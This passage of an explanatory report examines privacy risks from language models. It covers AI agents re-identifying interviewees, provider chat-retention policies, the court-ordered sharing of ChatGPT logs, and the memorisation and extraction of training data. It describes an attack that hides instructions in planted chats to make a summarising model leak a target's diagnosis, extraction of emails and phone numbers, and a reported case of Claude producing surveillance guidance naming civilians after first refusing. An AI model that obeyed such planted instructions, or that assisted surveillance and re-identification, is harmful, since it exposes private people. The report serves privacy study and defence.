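Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in all 1,250 real interviews. On the first pass, their system gave a confident answer for 124. Sixty of those answers pointed to the published dataset itself, three to a business, and 61 to a named individual. When the researchers reran the 60, 11 led to an individual. They then repeated the attack on all 72 interviews that had led to an individual and kept only those where the same person came up in at least three of four runs. That left 42. A second method had found one more, which brought the total to 43 interviews, or 3.4% of the 1,250.

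This is far below 48%, but the two figures do not conflict. Each synthetic interview was made from facts on its subject's public page. Most of the real interviewees came from the general workforce, and many may have no page that describes their work. The attack on the real interviews also used a smaller model than the best ones in the synthetic test.

The two figures also measure different things. For the synthetic interviews, Wen and Li could check each name. For the real ones, "verified" means that the system gave the same name three times, so a repeated mistake would pass and a correct name given only twice would fail. The true number of identifiable people could therefore be higher or lower than 43, and a stronger model would probably find more. Still, 3.4% is the better guide to the risk for a broad group of workers.

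### Outside data and the speed of change

One experiment helps separate the effect of more outside data from that of better methods. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a small language model fill in the personal details that people had masked in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. With general background material, such as court summaries and legal reports, the model recovered only about 5 to 8% of the direct identifiers. When its database included the original judgments, it recovered up to 82%.

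A version of the model built for step-by-step reasoning did modestly better. Its best score for all masked details was 15.3% with general background, compared with 14.5% for the ordinary version. With the original texts, it scored 57.2% and the ordinary version scored 48.7%, so the outside data made far more difference than the reasoning. The model was tiny by current standards and could not search the web, and the test counted recovered details, not named people. Court judgments may therefore not be safe from a current agent, despite these low rates.

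Wen and Li found something similar with much stronger models. When the right person's name appeared anywhere in a model's search results, the model gave the correct answer 91% of the time. But even with the best configuration, the name appeared for only 53% of the interviews. Someone with little information about them online is still hard to find, however well the model reasons.

AI agents also make it cheaper to gather outside data. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026) describes an agent that writes a dossier about a named person from sources that anyone can query online. The agent matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers, at one-eighteenth of the cost. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, puts the cost at $16 for the agent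 and nearly $300 for the investigators. It also reports that the researchers profiled about 140 people, and that 80% of the 89 who read their dossiers were shocked by something in them. Some dossiers contained evidence of affairs, unmentioned relatives or home addresses.

This was profiling, not re-identification, because the agent started with a known target. But the same method makes it easier to check a guess about whom a nameless record describes. If the clinic manager suspected that a particular nurse had written the messages, he could use an agent to gather, with little effort, the facts about her life that would confirm it.

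For free text, PCAST was right to warn that re-identification methods would improve, but the improvement came later than "near-term" suggested. The adapted Netflix method found almost nobody in the 2026 tests, and Lermen and colleagues write that earlier attacks had left pseudonymous online accounts largely unaffected. For roughly a decade after PCAST's report, the effort required to read through posts protected most people who wrote under a pseudonym.

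In 143 interviews where at least one model could identify the person, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of the people with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Wen and Li call this a qualitative shift within roughly a year, though part of the gap probably comes from the older model's small size. They built their interviews so that researchers can run the same test on later models, which could eventually supply the rate that PCAST never gave.

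None of these studies tested re-identification from a short table of coarse facts, and better reasoning cannot help a language model distinguish people whose entries are identical. The 2026 evidence therefore strengthens PCAST's case mainly for text, which contains many identifying details that a custodian cannot easily list in advance.

### Whether editing the text still helps

Companies that release text usually run software over it that masks the names of people, places and organisations. Wen and Li tried this on the 143 identifiable interviews. The models' average accuracy across 12 configurations fell from 75% to 62%, but the best single model still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. The share that at least one of the 12 identified may be higher. The software changed less than half a percent of the characters and left in the ordinary phrases that revealed who people were,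 such as a description of a job together with a project and the years it took.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and cut average accuracy to 34%. But an attacker can choose the best model or try several, and false details stopped every model on only 44 of the 143 interviews, leaving 69% open to at least one. Several models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of an interview and disregarded them as transcription errors. The method also fills a research dataset with false information.

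Wen and Li got nearly the same average, 35%, without adding falsehoods. They trained a small model on records of successful attacks to recognize passages that lead to a name, then deleted the passages it marked, which made up less than 3% of the text.

The same laboratory has also tested whether language models can rewrite interviews safely. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) selected 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. This standard is looser than the one used for the 43 matches. They edited the interviews in several ways, attacked each version with three AI models, and measured how much a researcher could still learn from it. For the last column of the table, they paired facts about each interviewee with facts about what that person had said, and counted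 how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Paired facts still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier AI anonymiser that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
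| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per word | 4–10 | 59% |

The ranges cover the three attacking models and, for AURA, several versions of the method. Detailed instructions gave worse protection than brief ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve. The basic difficulty with editing text is that the facts that make an interview worth reading often also identify the speaker.

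AURA uses a model with web search to work out which details could identify the speaker in each interview. It masks those passages, writes several possible replacements, and picks a version based first on how little it reveals and then on how much useful content it keeps. When the researchers limited AURA to a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation, the attackers identified 3 to 14 of the interviews instead of 0 to 7. For free text, this result favours HIPAA's Expert Determination over Safe Harbor's fixed list.

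The differentially private rows are for text with noise added word by word. At ε = 10, the noise made the interviews unreadable, so nobody could identify the speakers or learn anything from what they said. Even then the formal guarantee was weak, because the values of ε for a 1,000-word interview would add up to 10,000.

AURA's results are the best evidence that careful rewriting can defeat a current attack and keep most of the content. But AURA offers no formal guarantee. Seven out of 53 is still 13%, and even zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The three attackers were not the strongest models that Wen and Li tested, and anyone who keeps a copy of the rewritten text can attack it again with a later model. Li and colleagues advise custodians to test a release against several attackers and to tell participants about the remaining risk.

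A provider can also instruct its models not to identify people. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell to 22%, lower than with any editing method. Two models never gave the right name, while others behaved much as before. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, the right one had already appeared in its search results. This safeguard also depends on the provider, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

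### Misuse outside the laboratory

Nearly all of these results come from researchers measuring a risk. The fullest account of deliberate misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. These cases show that such misuse happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical.

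*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that the surveillance cases involved state-linked organisations, their contractors and spyware vendors. It also summarises a commentary by three researchers at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance. They explain that emigrant communities leave a lot of information on social media, messaging apps, public databases and organisations' websites, and that an AI assistant can turn it into reports on people's contacts, political views and whereabouts. That work used to require linguists, analysts and engineers. In one domestic case, Anthropic's model Claude at first refused to write a surveillance report but later produced guidance that named ten civilians.

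The Citizen Lab researchers note that Anthropic's report does not show that the surveillance led to physical attacks, and that the company was unsure who was behind some of the operations. The cases are more like Paleka and colleagues' profiling than the attacks on interviews, because the operators worked from public information rather than data that a custodian had de-identified.

There is less evidence about private individuals. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта*, an article for a Russian security news site, that new tools automatically link leaked data, accounts, addresses and locations, allowing people without investigative skills to carry out mass harassment. A trade-press report is a reason to look further, but it cannot establish how many people have been harmed.

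Public evidence that anyone has used a language model to re-identify people in a de-identified dataset for profit or revenge is still hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because such attackers keep quiet and AI companies can detect misuse only on their own systems. In another of the domestic surveillance cases, the operators had used Claude but ran the finished system entirely on a local model. Anthropic banned their account but could not stop the system, which was already in use.

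## Privacy claims about logged AI conversations

Chatbot companies store huge amounts of the kind of text that AI agents can now trace to its writers. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Companies use such logs to train models, catch abuse and study how people use AI, and often tell users that they de-identify the chats first.

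### How one user's messages add up

People tell a chatbot whatever details a useful answer requires, and they are not writing for an audience. The table shows five invented messages from one user over two months. A filter has removed every name.

| Message | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Write a university reference for [name]. I've taught her chemistry for two years. | The writer teaches chemistry to older pupils |
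| Apologise to the head for me. The last ferry is at 5.45, so I'll miss parents' evening again. | She lives across the water from the school |
| What's an easy organ piece for a funeral at [church]? The low D sticks. | She plays the organ in a church |
| I'm coeliac. Can I take my own food on a long flight? | She has coeliac disease |
| Draft a cover letter for the deputy head job at [school]. Nobody here knows I'm applying. | She is secretly looking for another job |

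Her colleagues would probably recognise her from her ferry commute and chemistry teaching. A stranger could identify her by elimination. Suppose the country has 30,000 chemistry teachers, one in 500 of them takes a ferry to work, one in 200 plays the organ in a church, and the two habits are unrelated. The expected number who do both is 30,000 / (500 × 200) = 0.3. By the same approximation as in the postcode example, a teacher who does both has a 74% chance (e^−0.3) of being the only one. The stranger would still need to find her, perhaps through a staff page and a parish newsletter, but an AI agent can do that search. The stranger would then learn about her illness and her job application.

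A custodian who deletes only sensitive details would leave in the ferry and the organ because they look harmless. Deleting everything that might identify her would also spoil the log for research. Someone studying how teachers use AI needs to know that she teaches, and someone checking a chatbot's medical advice needs to know her diagnosis.

A custodian can better protect a user by unlinking her messages, which AOL failed to do with its users' searches. Thousands of people might have written any one of the five messages. But researchers could then no longer follow a user over time, and a single long conversation may contain all five details anyway. Someone might also be able to relink her messages by her writing style.

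Better masking software does not solve this. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that masks people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. On a corrected version of a standard test, it found 98% of the details it was supposed to find. It has no category for a job, an illness or a commute, so it would leave nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool". The company uses a further-trained version in its own privacy work.

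### What the providers promise

A provider stores more than the chats. OpenAI also collects uploaded files, data from connected services, the user's IP address and general location, and the date and time of each request, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026).

Providers describe their de-identification in general terms. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in the company's training data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company separates chats from the user's ID and will filter or obscure sensitive data. Neither company gives a figure for how much personal information remains. Microsoft's *You’re in control* is more specific and lists names, phone numbers, device and account identifiers, postal and email addresses, and "sensitive personal data". Removing all of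 these would hide the teacher's illness but leave the mention of her ferry.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explain how long the companies keep consumers' chats. Google (2026) has a privacy hub for its Gemini apps, and Microsoft has an FAQ about Copilot. Business customers have separate terms.

| Provider | How long it keeps chats | What users can refuse |
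|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already de-identified them | Training, though rating an answer may submit the whole conversation |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years de-identified if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged for breaking the rules | Training, except on feedback and some uses of flagged chats |
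| Google (Gemini) | Until the user deletes them or an automatic limit passes, with exceptions | Use of chats to improve Google's AI, but not the creation of "anonymized data" from them |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 18 months by default | Training and personalisation, but not fixing faults, preventing abuse or improving performance |

At several of these companies, users lose control of their chats once the company has de-identified them. If the teacher allowed OpenAI to train on her messages and deletes them a year later, OpenAI need not delete a copy that it has already de-identified and separated from her account. Google does not let users refuse the processing that produces anonymised data. In an earlier version of its privacy hub, Google (2025) told users that it would keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if users deleted them, because it stored them separately from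 users' accounts. These exceptions are reasonable if the copies cannot be traced to anyone, but otherwise users lose the right to delete data that could expose them.

Anthropic's terms differ on this point. It introduced the five-year limit in autumn 2025 (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*) and promises not to train future models on chats that users have deleted. To keep that promise, it must be able to find those chats in its training data. The training copy of a chat therefore probably stays linked to the original for a time, which would make it pseudonymised, not anonymous. Anthropic may also keep data de-identified for research longer than its usual retention periods, with no stated upper limit.

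OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read users' chats to investigate abuse, help a user, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Anthropic says in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that it removes the user's ID before anyone reviews chats that users have shared for training. That hides the teacher's identity from a reviewer who doesn't know her, but one who went to her school could still recognise her from what she wrote.

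OpenAI also promises in its privacy policy not to re-identify de-identified data "unless required by law". This promise resembles the public commitment in the FTC's 2012 test, and it binds only OpenAI.

### Interviews and chats that anyone can download

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published the 1,250 interviews that Wen and Li later attacked. An AI interviewer had questioned 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. Anthropic had redacted some details, and the first independent attempt to recover them began within a day.

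Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, started with the scientists. A language model picked out the 24 who seemed to discuss published work, and an AI agent then searched the web for publications that matched each account. The agent rated its confidence as very high for seven. Li compared those transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six. Some of the six had described a thesis, which has a single author, but in other cases a match may only show that the interviewee is one of a paper's co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

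The interviewer had made the scientists easier to identify. It asked each of them to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, and its follow-up questions drew out further details that were identifying when combined. Chatbots also ask follow-up questions, so a similar problem could arise in ordinary chats.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted something in the person's academic profile. In both studies, the researchers judged the matches themselves and chose scientists who had talked about their research. Six and nine matches are 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists, still above the 3.4% that Wen and Li found across all the interviews.

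Being identified could harm the interviewees. Some had criticised their colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own technical skills, and others had described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might forbid. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

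If Anthropic's account is right, it relied on consent, which is a legitimate basis for publishing an interview, rather than on de-identification. But the interviewer had also told the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which a participant could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity. She would also have had to guess which ordinary facts an AI agent could combine to identify her, and any colleagues she criticised had not consented.

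For interviews completed since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish participants' de-identified responses, according to choices they make during the session. It says it may also combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude. Participants now have a more explicit choice, but they still have to judge what "de-identified" means.

Outside researchers have mostly studied chat logs through public datasets. Two widely used ones are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's creators collected about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared both datasets with chats from Claude and found that neither is typical of private use. WildChat had many requests for image prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which people tested a model's abilities and limits.

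Even so, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that WildChat contained several sensitive chats, which have since disappeared from it. The paper also prints examples of real medical messages, with patients' ages, symptoms and test results, though a few of these read like students' case studies. As with AOL's searches, removing the chats from the official version does not remove them from copies that people had already downloaded.

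Text that a user later publishes can also reveal who they are. Li cites a 2024 study by Brigham and colleagues that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles containing machine-written text. If a journalist asks a chatbot to draft a story and then publishes it under her own name, someone with the log can identify her by searching for the wording, even if the names in her request are masked.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

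A court can also order a company to share its logs. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles to build ChatGPT. The case is now one of 16 copyright lawsuits grouped together in a federal court in New York, according to the National Law Review (2026). To find out whether ChatGPT reproduced their work, the plaintiffs asked for users' conversations, and the dispute came to centre on a sample of 20 million.

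OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, arguing that producing everything would invade its users' privacy. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, warned that handing over the logs would ignore longstanding privacy standards. The plaintiffs wanted the whole sample. OpenAI's selection could show them examples of copying, but it would not reliably show how common copying was or what else people used ChatGPT for.

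Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the plaintiffs on 7 November 2025. She found that the logs could help test the copying claims, the damages and OpenAI's fair use defence, and that 20 million logs were few compared with the tens of billions OpenAI held. On privacy, she relied on both the de-identification OpenAI would carry out and a protective order that already limited what the parties could do with the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that when she refused to reconsider in December, she repeated that OpenAI had not shown how its users were at risk despite these safeguards. The confidentiality terms include an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

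District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that deferential test, Stein did not have to decide independently how well anyone could de-identify a conversation, so the ruling is weak support for the view that de-identified chats are safe.

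The court's reasoning resembles Rubinstein and Hartzog's because both depend on who receives the data and under what terms. A lawyer who searched the logs for her neighbour would risk a penalty from the judge, which makes the protective order a stronger control than most private contracts. But the order would not restrain someone who stole the logs, and 20 million conversations are a large target. Even if only one in 10,000 identified its writer, that would be 2,000 conversations.

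Sampling gives users some privacy protection, though neither side's privacy argument seems to have depended on it. Suppose OpenAI had 20 billion conversations and drew the 20 million at random, or one in a thousand. A user with 500 conversations would have a 39% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.999^500), but only a 9% chance of appearing more than once. The teacher's ferry, organ and job application would therefore rarely appear together unless she had mentioned them all in one conversation, which sampling would not split up.

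OpenAI's position in court is also in tension with its privacy policy. In the policy, OpenAI tells users that it de-identifies data "so that it no longer identifies you" and reserves the right to share such data with third parties, but in court it argued that de-identified conversations still put users' privacy at risk. It could answer that it trusts its chosen partners more than its opponents' lawyers, but it would then be conceding that users' privacy depends partly on who receives the data and not only on how the data is edited.

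In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont argues that a company that cared about privacy would not collect and keep so much data. A court cannot order a company to produce logs that it deleted before anyone sued. Once a lawsuit begins, though, the company may have to stop deleting logs. Until 26 September 2025, a separate order in the same case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's promise to delete such chats within 30 days has an exception for legal requirements like this one.

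In July 2026 the *Times* and other news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the protection of its users. At the start of November the parties were waiting for a ruling on fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

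### Reporting groups instead of conversations

A company can avoid sharing conversations at all by publishing only summaries of what many users do. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works, and the teacher's organ message can serve as an example:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. For the organ message it might write "find simple music for a funeral".
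2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. The teacher might end up in a group called "Choose music for ceremonies".
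5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

The system then arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to explore. Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include facts that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. They did not use differential privacy or k-anonymity, which are hard to apply to rich written descriptions, and instead applied several imperfect safeguards in sequence. When they audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no groups with private data. That is encouraging, but an audit of this size could easily miss a leak that affects one conversation in 100,000.

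In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, use the system. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations but received only the group descriptions and counts. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved people handing Claude consequential work, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Summaries can therefore answer useful questions, but they also make mistakes harder to catch, because nobody can read the conversations behind a misleading category. The teams tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

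Anthropic then gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to re-identify a user. They could not re-identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to require substantially more users per group, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

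The Imperial team worked from the published results, while Annamalai and colleagues tested an attacker who also sends chats to the system. He knows a few facts about his target, such as her age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn her disease. He plants chats that resemble hers so that the system will group them together, and hides instructions in them that push the summarising model to reveal what her chat contains. The minimum group size offers little protection here because the attacker wrote nearly all the chats in the group. Like k-anonymity, it relies on the other chats coming from real people with their own secrets.

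The researchers ran this attack on their own copy of the system, with invented medical chats mixed into a sample from WildChat. With Claude models, the attacker found the right disease less than twice as often as someone guessing from the known facts. But in roughly one case in six, the published summary revealed the disease, and the attacker could then be sure of it. The success rate fell steeply as the researchers added more conversations, to about one target in fifty with 100,000 conversations. They also found that the automatic check at the end of the process missed major leaks.

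Anthropic considers such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the sampling period only after a study is over, so the attacker would not know when to plant his chats. The chats would also have to be selected by random sampling and then get past both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious operators reportedly already send chatbots very large numbers of messages. Anthropic is probably right that the risk is small for a random user in a large study. But Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* contains the broader assurance that testing has validated that the outputs "contain no identifiable private information". The experiment undercuts that assurance, which rests on tests covering the attackers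 that Anthropic considered realistic.

Annamalai and colleagues point to an alternative called Urania, which summarises chats under a formal privacy guarantee known as differential privacy. This guarantee suits the problem because it does not depend on who wrote the other chats. Even if an attacker wrote all of them, the limit on what the results reveal about the teacher would still hold.

One way to build such a system is to sort conversations into a public list of topics and publish only noisy counts. A language model can then write descriptions from those counts, and the privacy guarantee also covers the descriptions because of post-processing immunity. The guarantee fails if the model sees the conversations while writing.

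The noise must be large enough to hide everything that one user contributes. Suppose the company counts at most ten conversations per user, puts each under a single topic and sets ε = 1 for the whole list. The usual method then gives an average error of ten conversations in each count, which is 0.2% of the total for a topic with 5,000 conversations but 20% for one with 50. A fixed list also misses topics that nobody thought to include, and Anthropic built Clio partly to discover uses and risks it had not anticipated.

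## Privacy claims about training data and trained models

Companies also use some of their stored chats to train new models, along with far more text from the web. A developer may then claim that it scrubbed personal details from the training data, that the trained model holds no personal data, or that the model will not reveal any. These are separate claims, though people often treat them as one, and each can be true when the others are false. PCAST wrote about records, which people can find, copy and delete, and did not consider any of these claims. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which the developer's software adjusts during training until the model predicts text well.

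Suppose a swimming club's website gives its secretary's mobile number, and an AI developer's software fails to remove it from the training data. The model may memorise the number. If a filter blocks phone numbers in the chatbot's answers, the developer can truthfully say that the chatbot doesn't reveal it, but anyone who obtains the model's weights can run the model without the filter. Even if the developer did remove the number before training, the chatbot may still find it by searching the web.

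### Scrubbing trillions of words

Google trained VaultGemma, a small language model it released in September 2025, on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nobody can read that much text, so developers rely on software to find personal details in it.

The simplest method is pattern matching. A rule for email addresses might look for letters, an @ sign, more letters, a dot and a short ending, but it would miss "jane at example dot org". Phone numbers are harder to match because many other numbers look similar. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) describes a rule that accepts only numbers with a plus sign and a country code, which greatly reduces false matches. The rule suits a study that needs reliable examples, but a developer who used it to scrub data would leave in every number written in local form.

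Names have no fixed format, so developers find them with models trained on labelled examples. For languages without a reliable model of this kind, the same study used a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-30B. Running such a model over trillions of tokens would take far more computing than pattern matching.

Published miss rates, from about 2% for OpenAI's Privacy Filter to 61% for a name detector on unfamiliar nursing notes, come from much smaller tests. If a web dataset contained a billion phone numbers and addresses, a 2% miss rate would leave 20 million in it. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) mentions filters for "certain personal information or other sensitive data" but gives no miss rate. A regulator could reasonably ask for one, measured on a hand-checked sample of the actual dataset in each of its main languages.

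Stricter filters would also damage the model. If the developer removed every name, the model could not learn who wrote *Hamlet* or who governs France, so someone has to decide which names are public enough to keep. The ordinary phrases that identify a person would still remain, as in the interviews that Wen and Li attacked.

### Memorised text and extractable text

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms that people often confuse. Memorisation means that the model has stored a piece of training text in some form in its weights, while extraction means that the text reappears in the model's output. In the usual test, researchers give the model 50 tokens (about 37 words) from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. A much shorter match may be a coincidence,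 because a good model can complete many common phrases that it never memorised.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such coincidences happen. The study tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. When asked for only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages, and the false-alarm rate on the later passages was 1.8%, about a quarter as high. When asked for 50 tokens, it reproduced 37 of the training passages (0.74%) and one later passage, which turned out to contain text the model had seen in training.

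This test checks only the continuation that the model considers most likely at each step. The researchers also calculated the probability of each true continuation, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, and compared it with the probabilities for the later passages. If there are N later passages and k of them score at least as high as a training passage, the chance of a score that high by coincidence is

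p = (1 + k) / (N + 1).

This method found evidence of memorisation for 2.64% of the training passages, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. That is more than three times the share that the model reproduced in the simpler test.

The comparison is a form of membership inference, or working out whether a particular text was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if a developer trained the model on an addiction clinic's records. The reliability of an attacker's results depends on what share of the texts he tests were in the training data. At the rates above, if half of them were, about 96% of the texts he flagged would have been in the training data, but if only one in 1,000 was, the figure would be about 3%.

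A developer cannot use a low score on an extraction test to show that a model holds no personal data, because a different prompt might bring the text out.

A model can memorise far more of a book than an attacker can extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was trained on, with a recent book by the same author, and found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word, or 18.7% with small errors allowed. The least probable of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. A claim that the model holds none of this text would therefore be false, even though in practice the model will not reveal those passages to someone who prompts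 it this way.

Memorisation of a bestseller is a poor guide to whether a model will memorise a private person's details, because many copies and quotations of the book are online. There was almost no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, another book in the test.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

An email address is too short for the 50-token test, so researchers must check whether the model's answer is real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. Its experiments therefore counted only addresses in the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) and *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) studied fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a smaller dataset.

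| Model | What the researchers asked for | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | A continuation of a blank email header, 5,000 times | 374 real addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron |
| LLaDA 8B, fine-tuned | Email addresses missing from Enron messages | 6.3% from messages it had seen, 0.1% from others |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | A phone number it had seen once, given the text before it | 33.5% |
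| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | The same | 44.8%, or over 94% of numbers it had seen five times |

These models are small by current standards, and GPT-J dates from 2021, so the table gives no rate for a leading chatbot. It is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its customers' messages. The model may memorise a number that appears only once in that data. The phone-number study also found that the model's confidence was a reliable sign that it had memorised a number, so an attacker would have some idea which answers to trust.

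Results also depend on what the attacker already has. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports that prompts containing the text that originally preceded an address recover more addresses than prompts containing only the person's name. But someone who has that text has probably seen the web page it came from, unless the owner has since taken the page down, so the name-only attack is a better measure of what a stranger could learn from the model.

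Repetition is the clearest cause of memorisation, as the results for Qwen show, so developers try to remove duplicate pages before training. Longer prompts extract more memorised text. In the LLaDA experiments, the rate of word-for-word extraction rose from 0.14% with 30 tokens of context to 0.90% with 70. Larger models tend to memorise more of the same data, but training methods also matter. Google found detectable memorisation in every ordinary version of its Gemma models, with lower rates in newer ones.

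Tests of a finished chatbot can miss much of the training data it is able to reproduce. Cooper explains that chatbots rarely repeat training data in response to the standard prompts because developers train them to behave as assistants. Cooper's co-author Javier Rando used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to alter ChatGPT, which then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. Refusals can also leak information. When Wen and Li told models not to identify people, 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described what distinguished the person.

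Extraction gives outsiders one way to check a developer's claims about a dataset they cannot see. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage almost word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues.

### Facts that no single record contains

A model can also expose someone without memorising any passage about her. Suppose the swimming club's website names its secretary and her town, a local newspaper reports that a teacher there has won an award, and a charity page thanks a teacher at the same school for writing about her epilepsy. No page says that the secretary has epilepsy. A model trained on all three might connect them when asked about her, and a test for 50-token matches would find nothing. Removing the phone number would not prevent this, nor would removing duplicates, since the three pages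 share no sentences.

Wen and Li's experiments without web search come closest to measuring this, because the invented interviews could not have been in the models' training data. When they were confident, two of the models still gave the right name more than 93% of the time, but they were confident much less often than with search. A club secretary would be harder to name than these interviewees, who had publicised themselves.

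The model may also combine facts about different people. If the epileptic teacher is actually one of the secretary's colleagues, the model has in that case wrongly attributed epilepsy to the secretary, and she cannot point to a page that needs correcting.

### VaultGemma and the cost of a guarantee

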